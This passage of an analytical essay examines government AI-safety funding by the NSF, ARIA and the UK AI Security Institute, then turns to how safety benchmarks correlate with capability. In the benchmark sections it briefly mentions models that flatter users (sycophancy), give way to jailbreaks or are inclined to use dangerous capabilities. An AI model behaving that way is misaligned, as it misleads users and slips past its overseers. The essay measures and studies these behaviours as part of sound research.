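The smaller grants offered up to $800,000 over three years, and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

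These requirements make crude relabelling difficult. The crystallographer in the earlier example, who just added a paragraph about renewable energy, would have struggled to fill in an equivalent form. But the requirements also favour people who already have a safety property in mind, a method for checking it and a machine to test it on. Applicants had to write a full 15-page project description, with no short first stage in which an outsider could try out an idea. They had only three months between the call and the first deadline, but almost eleven between the call and the second, so newcomers are more likely to have applied in the second round.

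Open Philanthropy had much less control over this program than over its own calls for proposals. Its staff could observe the review and read the proposals and anonymous reviews, but the NSF chose the winners. Any influence Open Philanthropy had on the selection therefore came mostly through the text of the call.

### The rule about side effects

The NSF excluded any project that would make a system safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Without this rule, almost anyone in machine learning could have applied, because a system that makes fewer mistakes overall will usually make fewer dangerous ones.

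The rule allows some research that would also speed up AI progress in general, though some AI safety advocates read it as excluding all such research. For example, a new tool for inspecting the inside of a neural network might help companies build more capable models, but it would still be in scope if its effect on safety didn't depend on better scores on standard benchmarks.

Three hypothetical projects to improve software that detects pedestrians illustrate how a reviewer could apply the rule. The numbers are pedestrians missed per 1,000.

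| | Standard test in clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 20 | 200 |
| Project A: a larger network | 10 | 100 |
| Project B: training on simulated fog | 20 | 100 |
| Project C: a larger network and simulated fog | 15 | 80 |

Projects A and B make the software equally safe in fog. Project A halves the misses everywhere, so its gain in fog looks like a side effect of better standard performance, and the rule would exclude it. Project B leaves the standard score unchanged, so its gain must come from something else.

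Project C is mixed. It cuts misses on the standard test by a quarter. If general improvements reduce misses in fog by the same proportion, they would bring the figure down from 200 to 150. The side effect's share of the whole gain is then

(200 − 150) / (200 − 80) = 42%

That is less than half, so the project doesn't improve safety "primarily" as a side effect. Researchers have since tested AI safety benchmarks for a similar distinction.

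NSF reviewers had no such figures because the projects hadn't started, so they had to guess from the proposed method where the gain would come from. The call also didn't require applicants to compare their system with one that had the same standard score, which would have been the simplest way to enforce the rule.

The applicant behind Project A could therefore satisfy the rule through wording alone. They would report only the results in fog and call them "resilience to tail-risks", one of the notions of safety listed in the call. They could promise that the system would miss no more than 10% of pedestrians in fog, state the assumptions behind the promise and describe a good test of it. All four sections would be true, but only a reviewer who asked about the standard score would notice that the safety gain came from a bigger network.

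Whether research counts as a safety gain under the rule also depends on which test is standard. Littman told Federal News Network that a face recognition system does much better after training on 120 varied faces than on 10,000 white ones. If the standard test consists mostly of white faces, better coverage of other faces would barely affect the score and would count as a safety gain. The same research would count as an ordinary accuracy improvement if the test were balanced.

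Even a perfect reviewer could use the rule only to separate safety research from general AI research, not to separate new work from old. A control engineer who has spent ten years proving that aircraft stay within safe limits would easily pass with a proposal to continue that work, and wouldn't have to misrepresent it.

### The first 11 projects

The NSF announced the program's first awards, worth $10.9 million in total, on October 31, 2023. A copy of the announcement from the agency's news feed has that date (NSF, 2023), and Benton's *NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* (2023) listed it the next day. Cooper's *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (2024) is dated June 28, 2024, but the news must have come out earlier, because Mallon's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023) had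 reported all 11 awards in December 2023.

The table classifies the projects using the short summaries the NSF published. Reinforcement learning, which appears three times, means learning by trial and error from rewards.

| Universities | Main method | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting unfamiliar data | None in particular |
| Princeton | Monitoring a system and intervening | Robots and vehicles |
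| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Cooperative decisions and stress tests | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning | None in particular |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with guarantees | Robots |
| Harvard | Mathematical guarantees | Generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Adaptive control | Autonomous systems |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Robust learning and control | Robots |
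| Virginia | Stress tests that use reinforcement learning | Self-driving vehicles |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Verification | Autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verification | Generative AI |

Six of the 11 projects are about robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems, two are about generative AI, one is about power systems, and two have no particular application. Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project and the Nebraska project as general methods would reduce the six to four. Reclassifying even one project changes a category's share by about 9 percentage points. The NSF's summaries don't show how it divided the money.

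The announcement presented the program as covering "autonomous and generative AI technologies", although the call's stated objective had not mentioned generative AI. Mentioning it had become advantageous by October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out. The funder was mildly relabelling the program, since only two projects fitted the generative AI part of the description. We can't tell whether few people proposed work on generative AI or the reviewers preferred other proposals.

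Awards from the second round began in October 2024. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes an award to Tianyi Zhang at Purdue for work on the safety of self-driving cars and delivery drones. Another went to Andreas Malikopoulos at Cornell and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech for work on safely combining two kinds of machine learning. Both awards fit the pattern of the first round.

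The public abstract of the Cornell and Georgia Tech award opens with sentences taken almost word for word from the call. For example, it repeats that fixed test sets provide "only limited assurance when exposed to unprecedented conditions", but changes "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. A topic similarity score would therefore rate the abstract as extremely close to the call, whatever research the team went on to do.

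The copying doesn't mean the research is irrelevant. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025), a set of slides from the program's 2025 meeting, lists specific aims, including a way to monitor a system for unsafe behaviour and a learning method that settles within a guaranteed time. Vamvoudakis already specialised in reinforcement learning, control and safe autonomy, so this looks like honest translation with some careless writing at the start.

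### Four teams before and after

The first-round winners' publications suggest that they largely continued their earlier research. Sharon Li of Wisconsin co-wrote a well-known 2017 paper on detecting images unlike a network's training data. By 2022 Li's group was training such detectors on unlabelled "wild" data, much as the title of the award, "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild", suggests. Since winning, the group has applied a similar approach to a new problem, using unlabelled data to detect false statements by language models.

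The Illinois and South Carolina team promised a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". In a Simplex design, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over when a more complicated one misbehaves. Two members, Naira Hovakimyan and Xiaofeng Wang, had published an earlier version, L1Simplex, with Lui Sha in 2013. Tucker reports that Xiaofeng Wang was once a postdoc in Hovakimyan's laboratory. The third member, Shenlong Wang, came from computer science, so the grant may have added something from outside control engineering.

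Hoang-Dung Tran at Nebraska and Weiming Xiang at Augusta were publishing together on neural network verification by 2018. The abstract of their award, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Augusta University), describes a plan to add quantitative assessments to the usual yes-or-no verdicts. Tran had already published a quantitative method in the spring of 2023, before the award, which suggests that the plan was not a change of direction. Xiang (2025), under the same title, reports progress on compressed networks and other models that are easier to verify.

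Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at Pennsylvania had both worked on robust control and machine learning. They told Mallon that a major novelty of their project was a theory of which data are most useful for safety. A four-legged robot, for example, learns little from walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping on a patch of oil. The theory would measure that difference. This is a new question within their existing field, and the grant may well have given them the time and students to pursue it.

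Pappas's publications also show why simply comparing papers from before and after an award can mislead. In October 2023, shortly before the NSF's announcement, Pappas co-wrote two papers on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards. Later papers extended this work to robots. A study of topic change would find a large shift around the time of the award, but the grant could hardly have caused it. The NSF's call had even excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

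These four cases are only illustrations, and all involve researchers with long records in a related area. The two generative AI projects might show more change.

### A shared field or more of the same

The four teams' publications suggest that the money paid established safety engineers for what they already did, rather than drawing them into a field that they shared with AI safety researchers. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) also supports this reading. It reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for investigators from both rounds, and describes most of them as having their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods.

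Larks was therefore largely right about who would win NSF money, although the prediction was about a different program. But most of these researchers didn't need to reframe their work as safety, because keeping a robot from hitting people is safety in the ordinary sense, and NSF had asked for such work. Whether they diluted the field depends on how one defines it. Someone worried mainly about highly capable AI pursuing the wrong goals would find little about that in the first 11 summaries.

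Most of the evidence for a shared field comes from meetings. The NSF wanted to "create a community of researchers", and required grant winners to attend an annual meeting. The organisers of the 2025 workshop invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models because they thought the program's investigators didn't cover enough of AI safety. One of the workshop's four discussion groups dealt with attacks and defences, the subject the call for proposals had excluded.

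The participants then wrote a research agenda of their own. They argued that designers should treat safety as a goal equal to accuracy, and that this would require specialists in human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, large general-purpose models and formal methods. Their open questions went well beyond robots and included how to defend a group of cooperating AI agents when one of them is wrong but persuasive.

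That is some evidence that the program broadened what its researchers talked about, but weaker evidence about what they worked on. Sixteen months after the first awards, *Science of Safe AI* described the different communities as "just beginning" to address the problem from their own perspectives. Its argument that governments should pay for this research, because companies find it hard to make money from safety, is plausible, but it comes from people who would receive the funding.

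The grants seem mostly to have supported existing lines of research while introducing the researchers to new colleagues. If the introductions mattered, they should eventually change who writes papers with whom. The NSF told applicants to start their titles with "SLES", so the awards are easy to find. A study could match the winners with researchers who won ordinary grants for cyber-physical systems in the same years, then count how many papers each group wrote with people from the other three communities before and after the grants. The agency's files on rejected applicants would allow a second comparison, although with about 20 awards only a large effect would be detectable.

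### After the two rounds

The NSF planned only two rounds and has since archived the call. The program's page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, names no successor, but the agency still funds closely related work. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an award to the University of Florida, running from 2025 to 2030, to check the assumptions behind such systems and help them recover when an assumption fails. That project would have fitted the archived call well.

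This makes it hard to judge whether the program had a lasting effect on what researchers study. Control engineers could get NSF money for safe learning-enabled systems before the program existed, and they still can, so their continued work on the topic would be weak evidence that the program influenced them. It would be stronger evidence if the Harvard and UCLA teams kept working on guarantees for generative AI, because that subject had a shorter history at the agency. It is too early to know whether they will, since the larger grants can run for four years and the second round's three-year awards don't end until September 2027.

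## British government funding for AI safety: ARIA and the AI Security Institute

Many of the NSF's grant winners sought mathematical guarantees that a system is safe. A larger British programme, Safeguarded AI, began with much the same aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, launched it in 2024 and has backed it with £59 million. Another government body, the AI Security Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI and has organised £27 million of grants for alignment research. Both bodies published research agendas and later dropped funding they had announced.

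### A gatekeeper for AI systems

The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, argued that the usual tests can find problems in an AI system but can't show that there are none. If a company asks a model a thousand questions and gets no unsafe answers, users can still ask something that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of the form

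for every condition C in the model: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

where the limit p holds across an infinite range of conditions instead of a sample.

Dalrymple called the system for enforcing this a "gatekeeper". For a power grid, engineers and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of how demand varies and equipment fails. They would define safety, for example as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller causes a blackout. Another AI system would learn to run the grid, and AI would search for a proof that this controller meets the requirement under every condition in the model. Before anyone switched the controller on, a small, trusted program would check the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

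The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the engineers forgot that a heatwave can disable several power lines at once, the proof wouldn't cover heatwaves. Dalrymple therefore also wanted people to audit the models, and wanted software to watch for events that didn't fit them.

Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would lead companies and governments to agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. An appendix models this decision as a game in which two players each choose between the safe route and ordinary AI development. He assumed, among other things, a 50% chance of an accident on the ordinary route and 0.6% on the safe one. These assumptions give each player the following payoffs:

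| | The other player chooses safe | The other player chooses ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose ordinary | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by making the same choice as the other. If q is the chance that the other player chooses the safe route, that route is better when

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 57%. The inputs are rough assumptions, but they show why the plan needed a consensus. A player who doubts that the other will choose the safe route has little reason to choose it either.

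Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection.

| Technical area | Work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | A mathematical language for models, safety requirements and proofs, and software for using it | Nobody can specify formally what "safe" means in the real world |
| 2. Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and trains controllers that can pass | Such systems wouldn't be competitive |
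| 3. Applications | Trials in areas such as power grids and supply chains | Nobody would use them |

Dalrymple had planned to start the applications last. After feedback on the first draft, he moved them up to second, so that potential users could influence the tools before anyone built them.

### The first grant winners

ARIA began with the theory behind the first area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) invited researchers to develop the mathematical language, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 resulting projects. British universities lead 13 of them. Nine projects have a leader whose earlier work Dalrymple had cited in the thesis, so these researchers were close to the agenda before ARIA offered any money. Some of the other leaders may have been just as close.

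Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh, for example, proposed to build on quasi-Borel spaces, according to ARIA. He had helped to introduce this mathematical setting for probability in 2017. Only 8 of the 22 project titles mention AI, machine learning or neural networks, and the others include "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". The theorists had little need to relabel their work, because ARIA was asking for the mathematics itself.

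At least one of the winners, Vanessa Kosoy, had already worked on AI alignment. Dalrymple noted that Kosoy and a colleague, motivated entirely by AI safety, had independently found much the same mathematical structure as three computer scientists who were studying how to reason about programs. When the mathematics is this general, a topic similarity score can't distinguish a researcher who has taken up AI safety from one who has only found a new funder for the same work.

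ARIA could also redirect the theorists during their grants. Dalrymple expected them to reconsider their problems every few months and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. This arrangement gives a funder more influence than an ordinary grant does, though it would take interviews or progress reports to show how much ARIA used it.

The later calls sought different kinds of people. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, had won funding to work on applications. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains operate.

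### An £18 million call with no winner

The machine-learning area was to receive a single award of £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA opened the competition on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). The money had to go to a British non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could set up such a body but could not host the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security.

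Applying took a lot of work. ARIA expected 30 to 50 pages, with up to 10 on the technical plans and up to 40 on the organisation. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA (2025) had offered to fund one or two people on each of up to five teams for three and a half months to write a full proposal, a total of 17.5 to 35 person-months for five teams.

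ARIA did not award the £18 million. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. Close to the application deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not choose a winner. The officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and they stopped the competition.

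Dalrymple asked whether the work on his own agenda would happen without the funder's money, a test that funders often skip. If companies were about to build AI that could write models and find proofs, £18 million would have added little. Stopping also spared the applicants weeks of review and interviews for an award they probably wouldn't get.

The difficulty of the call may also have contributed to the cancellation. A winner would have had to found an institution, recruit leading researchers and meet demanding security standards for a programme due to finish at the end of 2027. In 2024 Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether ARIA could attract strong enough participants to this area. If the bids looked weak, cancelling would have been easier, but Dalrymple did not give this as a reason.

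The cancelled call could help to measure the application effect. In most competitions, the strongest applicants win, so those who applied without receiving the grant tend to be weaker. Here nobody received it, and the reason had more to do with AI progress than with any one proposal. A researcher could follow the funded teams to see whether they pursued a smaller version of their plans, found another funder or went back to earlier work. But five teams at most is a tiny sample, and ARIA had picked them because they already wanted to do this work.

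### The second thesis

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction: AI had advanced faster than expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. In terms of Dalrymple's game, players had become less confident that the others would choose the safe route.

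| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Tests can't guarantee that powerful AI is safe | AI writes software faster than people can verify it |
| How the programme reduces risk | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Software and infrastructure that are harder to attack |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a new organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
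| First applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and others | Cybersecurity |

The 2024 thesis listed many possible applications, but not cybersecurity. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. If all of this comes from the programme's £59 million, it makes up 37% of the budget. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches.

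The new agenda therefore moved a lot of money. It is harder to tell whether it has changed what the eight teams study, because specialists have been proving software correct for decades. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme, which used such proofs to protect systems including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple first suggested a verified firewall as a demonstration. AI-assisted hacking is a good reason to work on cybersecurity, but ARIA may also have chosen it because of its leaders' experience.

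The application teams lost the most because ARIA dropped the second phase, which was to turn two to four of their subjects into products or pilots. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. A team such as HASH's could still use its interviews and models with industrial partners. Other teams may have spent their grants working out what customers needed from a system that ARIA no longer planned to build for them.

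ARIA changed the programme's purpose but left the theorists' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged, so they could carry on with the same work. By August 2026, seven of the 22 projects had closed, but ARIA had already marked all seven as closed before the pivot. The two theses describe the theory in similar terms and set the same technical condition on the systems that the language must cover.

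There is slight evidence that some of the researchers ARIA funded have moved towards engineering. Ammann cites a 2026 paper by two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Both specialise in category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures fit together. Studying how things combine is typical of their field, but Lyapunov functions are closer to what ARIA wanted. A comparison with category theorists who had no ARIA grant would show whether this is part of a wider trend.

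### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025. It raised money from ARIA, other governments, charities and AI companies. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, which are to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. It lists questions for different disciplines under these goals, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental.

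This arrangement let a researcher go straight to the questions nearest their own field. The institute encouraged anyone who saw "connections between your research and these challenges" to apply, whether or not their problem was on the list. Inviting researchers to describe existing work in terms of alignment makes the agenda less intimidating to outsiders, but it also makes relabelling easier than the NSF's four compulsory sections did. Some parts of the list were more detailed, mainly because the institute's staff and collaborators had worked on those areas.

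The project reportedly drew over 800 applications. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first awards in February 2026. About £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, would support some 60 projects in eight countries. About 7.5% of applications succeeded, with an average award of £450,000. Divided among all applications, the funding comes to about £34,000 each.

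If Myers's estimates hold outside biomedicine, that sum would attract few people from distant subjects. But winners could also get computing power and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The advice may matter more to newcomers than to people who already know the topic.

The government's announcement doesn't break the awards down by discipline or show how many of the leaders were new to alignment. The seven members of the advisory board come from machine learning, theoretical computer science, psychology and AI safety, which suggests that the institute wanted a broad mix. But a mix of disciplines among the award winners would be weak evidence that anyone had changed direction, because a psychologist who wins a grant may have already spent years studying how people judge AI systems.

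A useful classification would use papers from before the call to record whether each leader had worked on alignment and whether they had used the methods in their proposal. In a hypothetical example, 36 of the 60 leaders are new to alignment, but 30 of those 36 are applying methods they already use.

| | Familiar methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked on alignment | 20 | 4 |
| New to alignment | 30 | 6 |

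A funder could truthfully report that 60% of its winners were newcomers, although only 10% had changed both their subject and their methods. The institute might have most wanted the 30 in the lower left, since it organised the agenda to attract different kinds of expertise.

The rejected applicants would make a good comparison group. There were about 740 of them, against roughly 260 in the Future of Life Institute's call of 2015. Even so, the small number of winners limits what a study could find. If s is the standard deviation of researchers' changes in topic similarity, the smallest difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

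2.8 × s × √(1/60 + 1/740) ≈ 0.38s

A smaller funding effect could easily go unnoticed, as may have happened in the Swedish study.

### The missing second round

The February announcement promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had added a notice to *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The notice gives no reason, but says the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

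This matters more for newcomers than for people who already work on alignment. Rejected applicants who spent the spring improving their proposals may now have to look for another funder or return to an old topic. Philanthropic calls like Open Philanthropy's in 2025 may help some of them. The first winners also can't count on a second grant to continue their work.

Cancellations also make a funder's next announcement less persuasive. To someone who is deciding whether to prepare for a future call, its value is roughly

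chance that the call opens × chance of winning × size of the award

If the second round had offered the same odds and awards as the first, the chance to apply would have been worth about £34,000 to a researcher who was sure the round would open, and about £17,000 to one who thought it had a 50% chance of opening. ARIA had good reasons to cancel its machine-learning call, and the institute may have too. But a funder that often changes its plans will probably have to offer more money, or pay people to prepare their bids as ARIA did.

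### From "Safety" to "Security"

The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government changed the name, it said the institute would focus on risks such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. If this change affected what the institute funded, its grants should have moved towards security.

The institute announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants under its old name, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and awarded them under its new one. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 winners from over 300 applications, each receiving up to £200,000. Outside reviewers and a panel assessed the proposals, but the institute made the final selection. Based on their titles and the institute's short descriptions, the projects divide roughly as follows.

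| Main subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI in particular sectors and workplaces | 8 |
| How AI agents interact | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 |
| False information | 2 |
| Security of AI agents and computing | 2 |
| Learning from failures, and accountability | 2 |
| How AI makes hard choices | 1 |

Several projects would fit more than one group. Only three are clearly about security, even counting one on disinformation during security incidents. Others deal with court decisions, AI training for union members and the use of language models in hospitals. The institute still funded this work after changing its name, though applicants had responded to a programme designed before the change.

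The Alignment Project is a better test because it began after the renaming. Its agenda uses the new vocabulary, referring to "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" and to "our collective security". But the project funds research on how to keep AI systems from acting against people's intentions, which is among the oldest questions in AI safety. The institute had added the word "security" to a subject it could equally well have funded under its old name. The UK Government likewise described another research fund as tackling "AI security and safety challenges".

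The 20 systemic grants cost at most £4 million in total, while the Alignment Project awarded nearly seven times that amount. The largest known increase in the institute's grants after the renaming was therefore for alignment, rather than for work on the weapons, hacking and crime risks that the government had emphasised. Outside funders who wanted to support alignment provided part of this increase, so it doesn't reflect the government's priorities alone.

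These two programmes can't show what the institute would have funded under its old name. It might have run a second round of systemic grants or supported more research on bias. Its internal plans from late 2024 would be the best evidence, because they would show which funding calls it was preparing before the government changed the name.

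## The "AI safety" label and safetywashing

"Safety" has no settled meaning in AI, so the AI Security Institute could have funded alignment research under either its current name or its former one, the AI Safety Institute. The lack of a settled meaning also makes it hard to say when someone is misusing the word. Both companies and researchers are accused of "safetywashing", but the accusation means something different in each case.

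The older meaning of "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", which is when a company exaggerates what it does for the environment. An AI company safetywashes if it advertises its concern for safety but does little about it, for example by publicizing its safety team while giving the team hardly any power. People in AI ethics were apparently using the word by 2018, and it spread through online discussions of AI risk around 2022. An early target of the accusation was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate any software and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

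A safety team that a company set up for publicity may still do useful research. Greenwashing can do some good in the same way. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels saves water, even if it mainly wants a smaller laundry bill.

The second meaning comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Here, safetywashing means presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer trains a larger model, finds that it makes fewer mistakes on a truthfulness test, and announces a safety advance. The NSF's reviewers had to guess whether a project's safety gain would merely reflect greater general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues tried to measure the link between safety scores and capability.

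### From benchmark scores to a correlation

Their method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, such as a set of maths problems. Some benchmarks are harder or more spread out than others, so they standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

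capability score = w(1) × z(1) + w(2) × z(2) + … + w(b) × z(b)

where z(j) is the model's standardised result on benchmark j and w(j) is the weight of that benchmark.

Next they score each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compare how the models rank on it with how they rank on capability. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

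Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −1.0 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 90 | 1.5 | 75 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 1.0 | 55 | 90 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on both capability benchmarks. With two positively correlated benchmarks, each gets a weight of 1/√2, so the model's capability score is (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2 = −2.0.

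If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

On truthfulness, only C and E are out of order, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For refusing harmful requests, the squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 0. A developer that replaced model A with model D could report that truthfulness had risen from 30 to 75, even if nobody there had worked on truthfulness. The same change would lower its score for refusing harmful requests.

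### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues applied this to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. The main component explained 70.8% of the variation between the models. They reported correlations as percentages and treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
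|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
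| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Among the language benchmarks in the main results, QuALITY had the highest correlation with capability and the biosecurity test had the lowest. Neither result is surprising, because QuALITY is a reading test that researchers borrowed for safety experiments, and a model's biosecurity score falls whenever it correctly answers a question about dangerous biology. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

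The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

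Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated just because it knows more.

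The choice of models probably raised some of the correlations. Eight of the 26 models were versions of Qwen-1.5, with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. The smallest models do badly on almost any test that requires understanding a question, so including them strengthens the correlation between capability and scores on such tests. Among models of similar ability, the correlation could be much weaker.

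### Newer models and benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the closest later study, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It broadly supports the 2024 results. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

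The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, though developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

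Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. Agreement between benchmarks was more closely related to whether another AI model graded the answers than to whether the benchmarks covered the same concept. A benchmark's low correlation with capability may therefore reflect how it is graded rather than a distinct safety property. A benchmark that gave models random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

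Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. When they counted correct decisions on safe and unsafe records equally, the correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model recognised a safe record, the correlation was 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested, before they expanded the sample to 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared with more models, as the correlation between them went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

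R-Judge has another flaw that a capability correlation wouldn't reveal. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and some now do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was far more inclined to use dangerous capabilities. *PropensityBench* treated the LMArena rating as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had tested it as a measure of alignment, when LMArena was called Chatbot Arena.

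*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, general knowledge correlated at −0.47 with attack success and 0.84 with cultural sensitivity. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and 0.23. These adjusted correlations measure whether a model that is unusually knowledgeable in one language is also unusually safe in it. They don't measure whether more capable models are safer overall, which was Ren and colleagues' question.

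### Safety problems that improve with capability

Research can be valuable even if its benchmark closely tracks capability. A medical chatbot that invents drug doses is dangerous, and a more capable model that doesn't is safer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which sorted 80 company papers into 11 approaches, notes that such research can make a system both safer and more capable.

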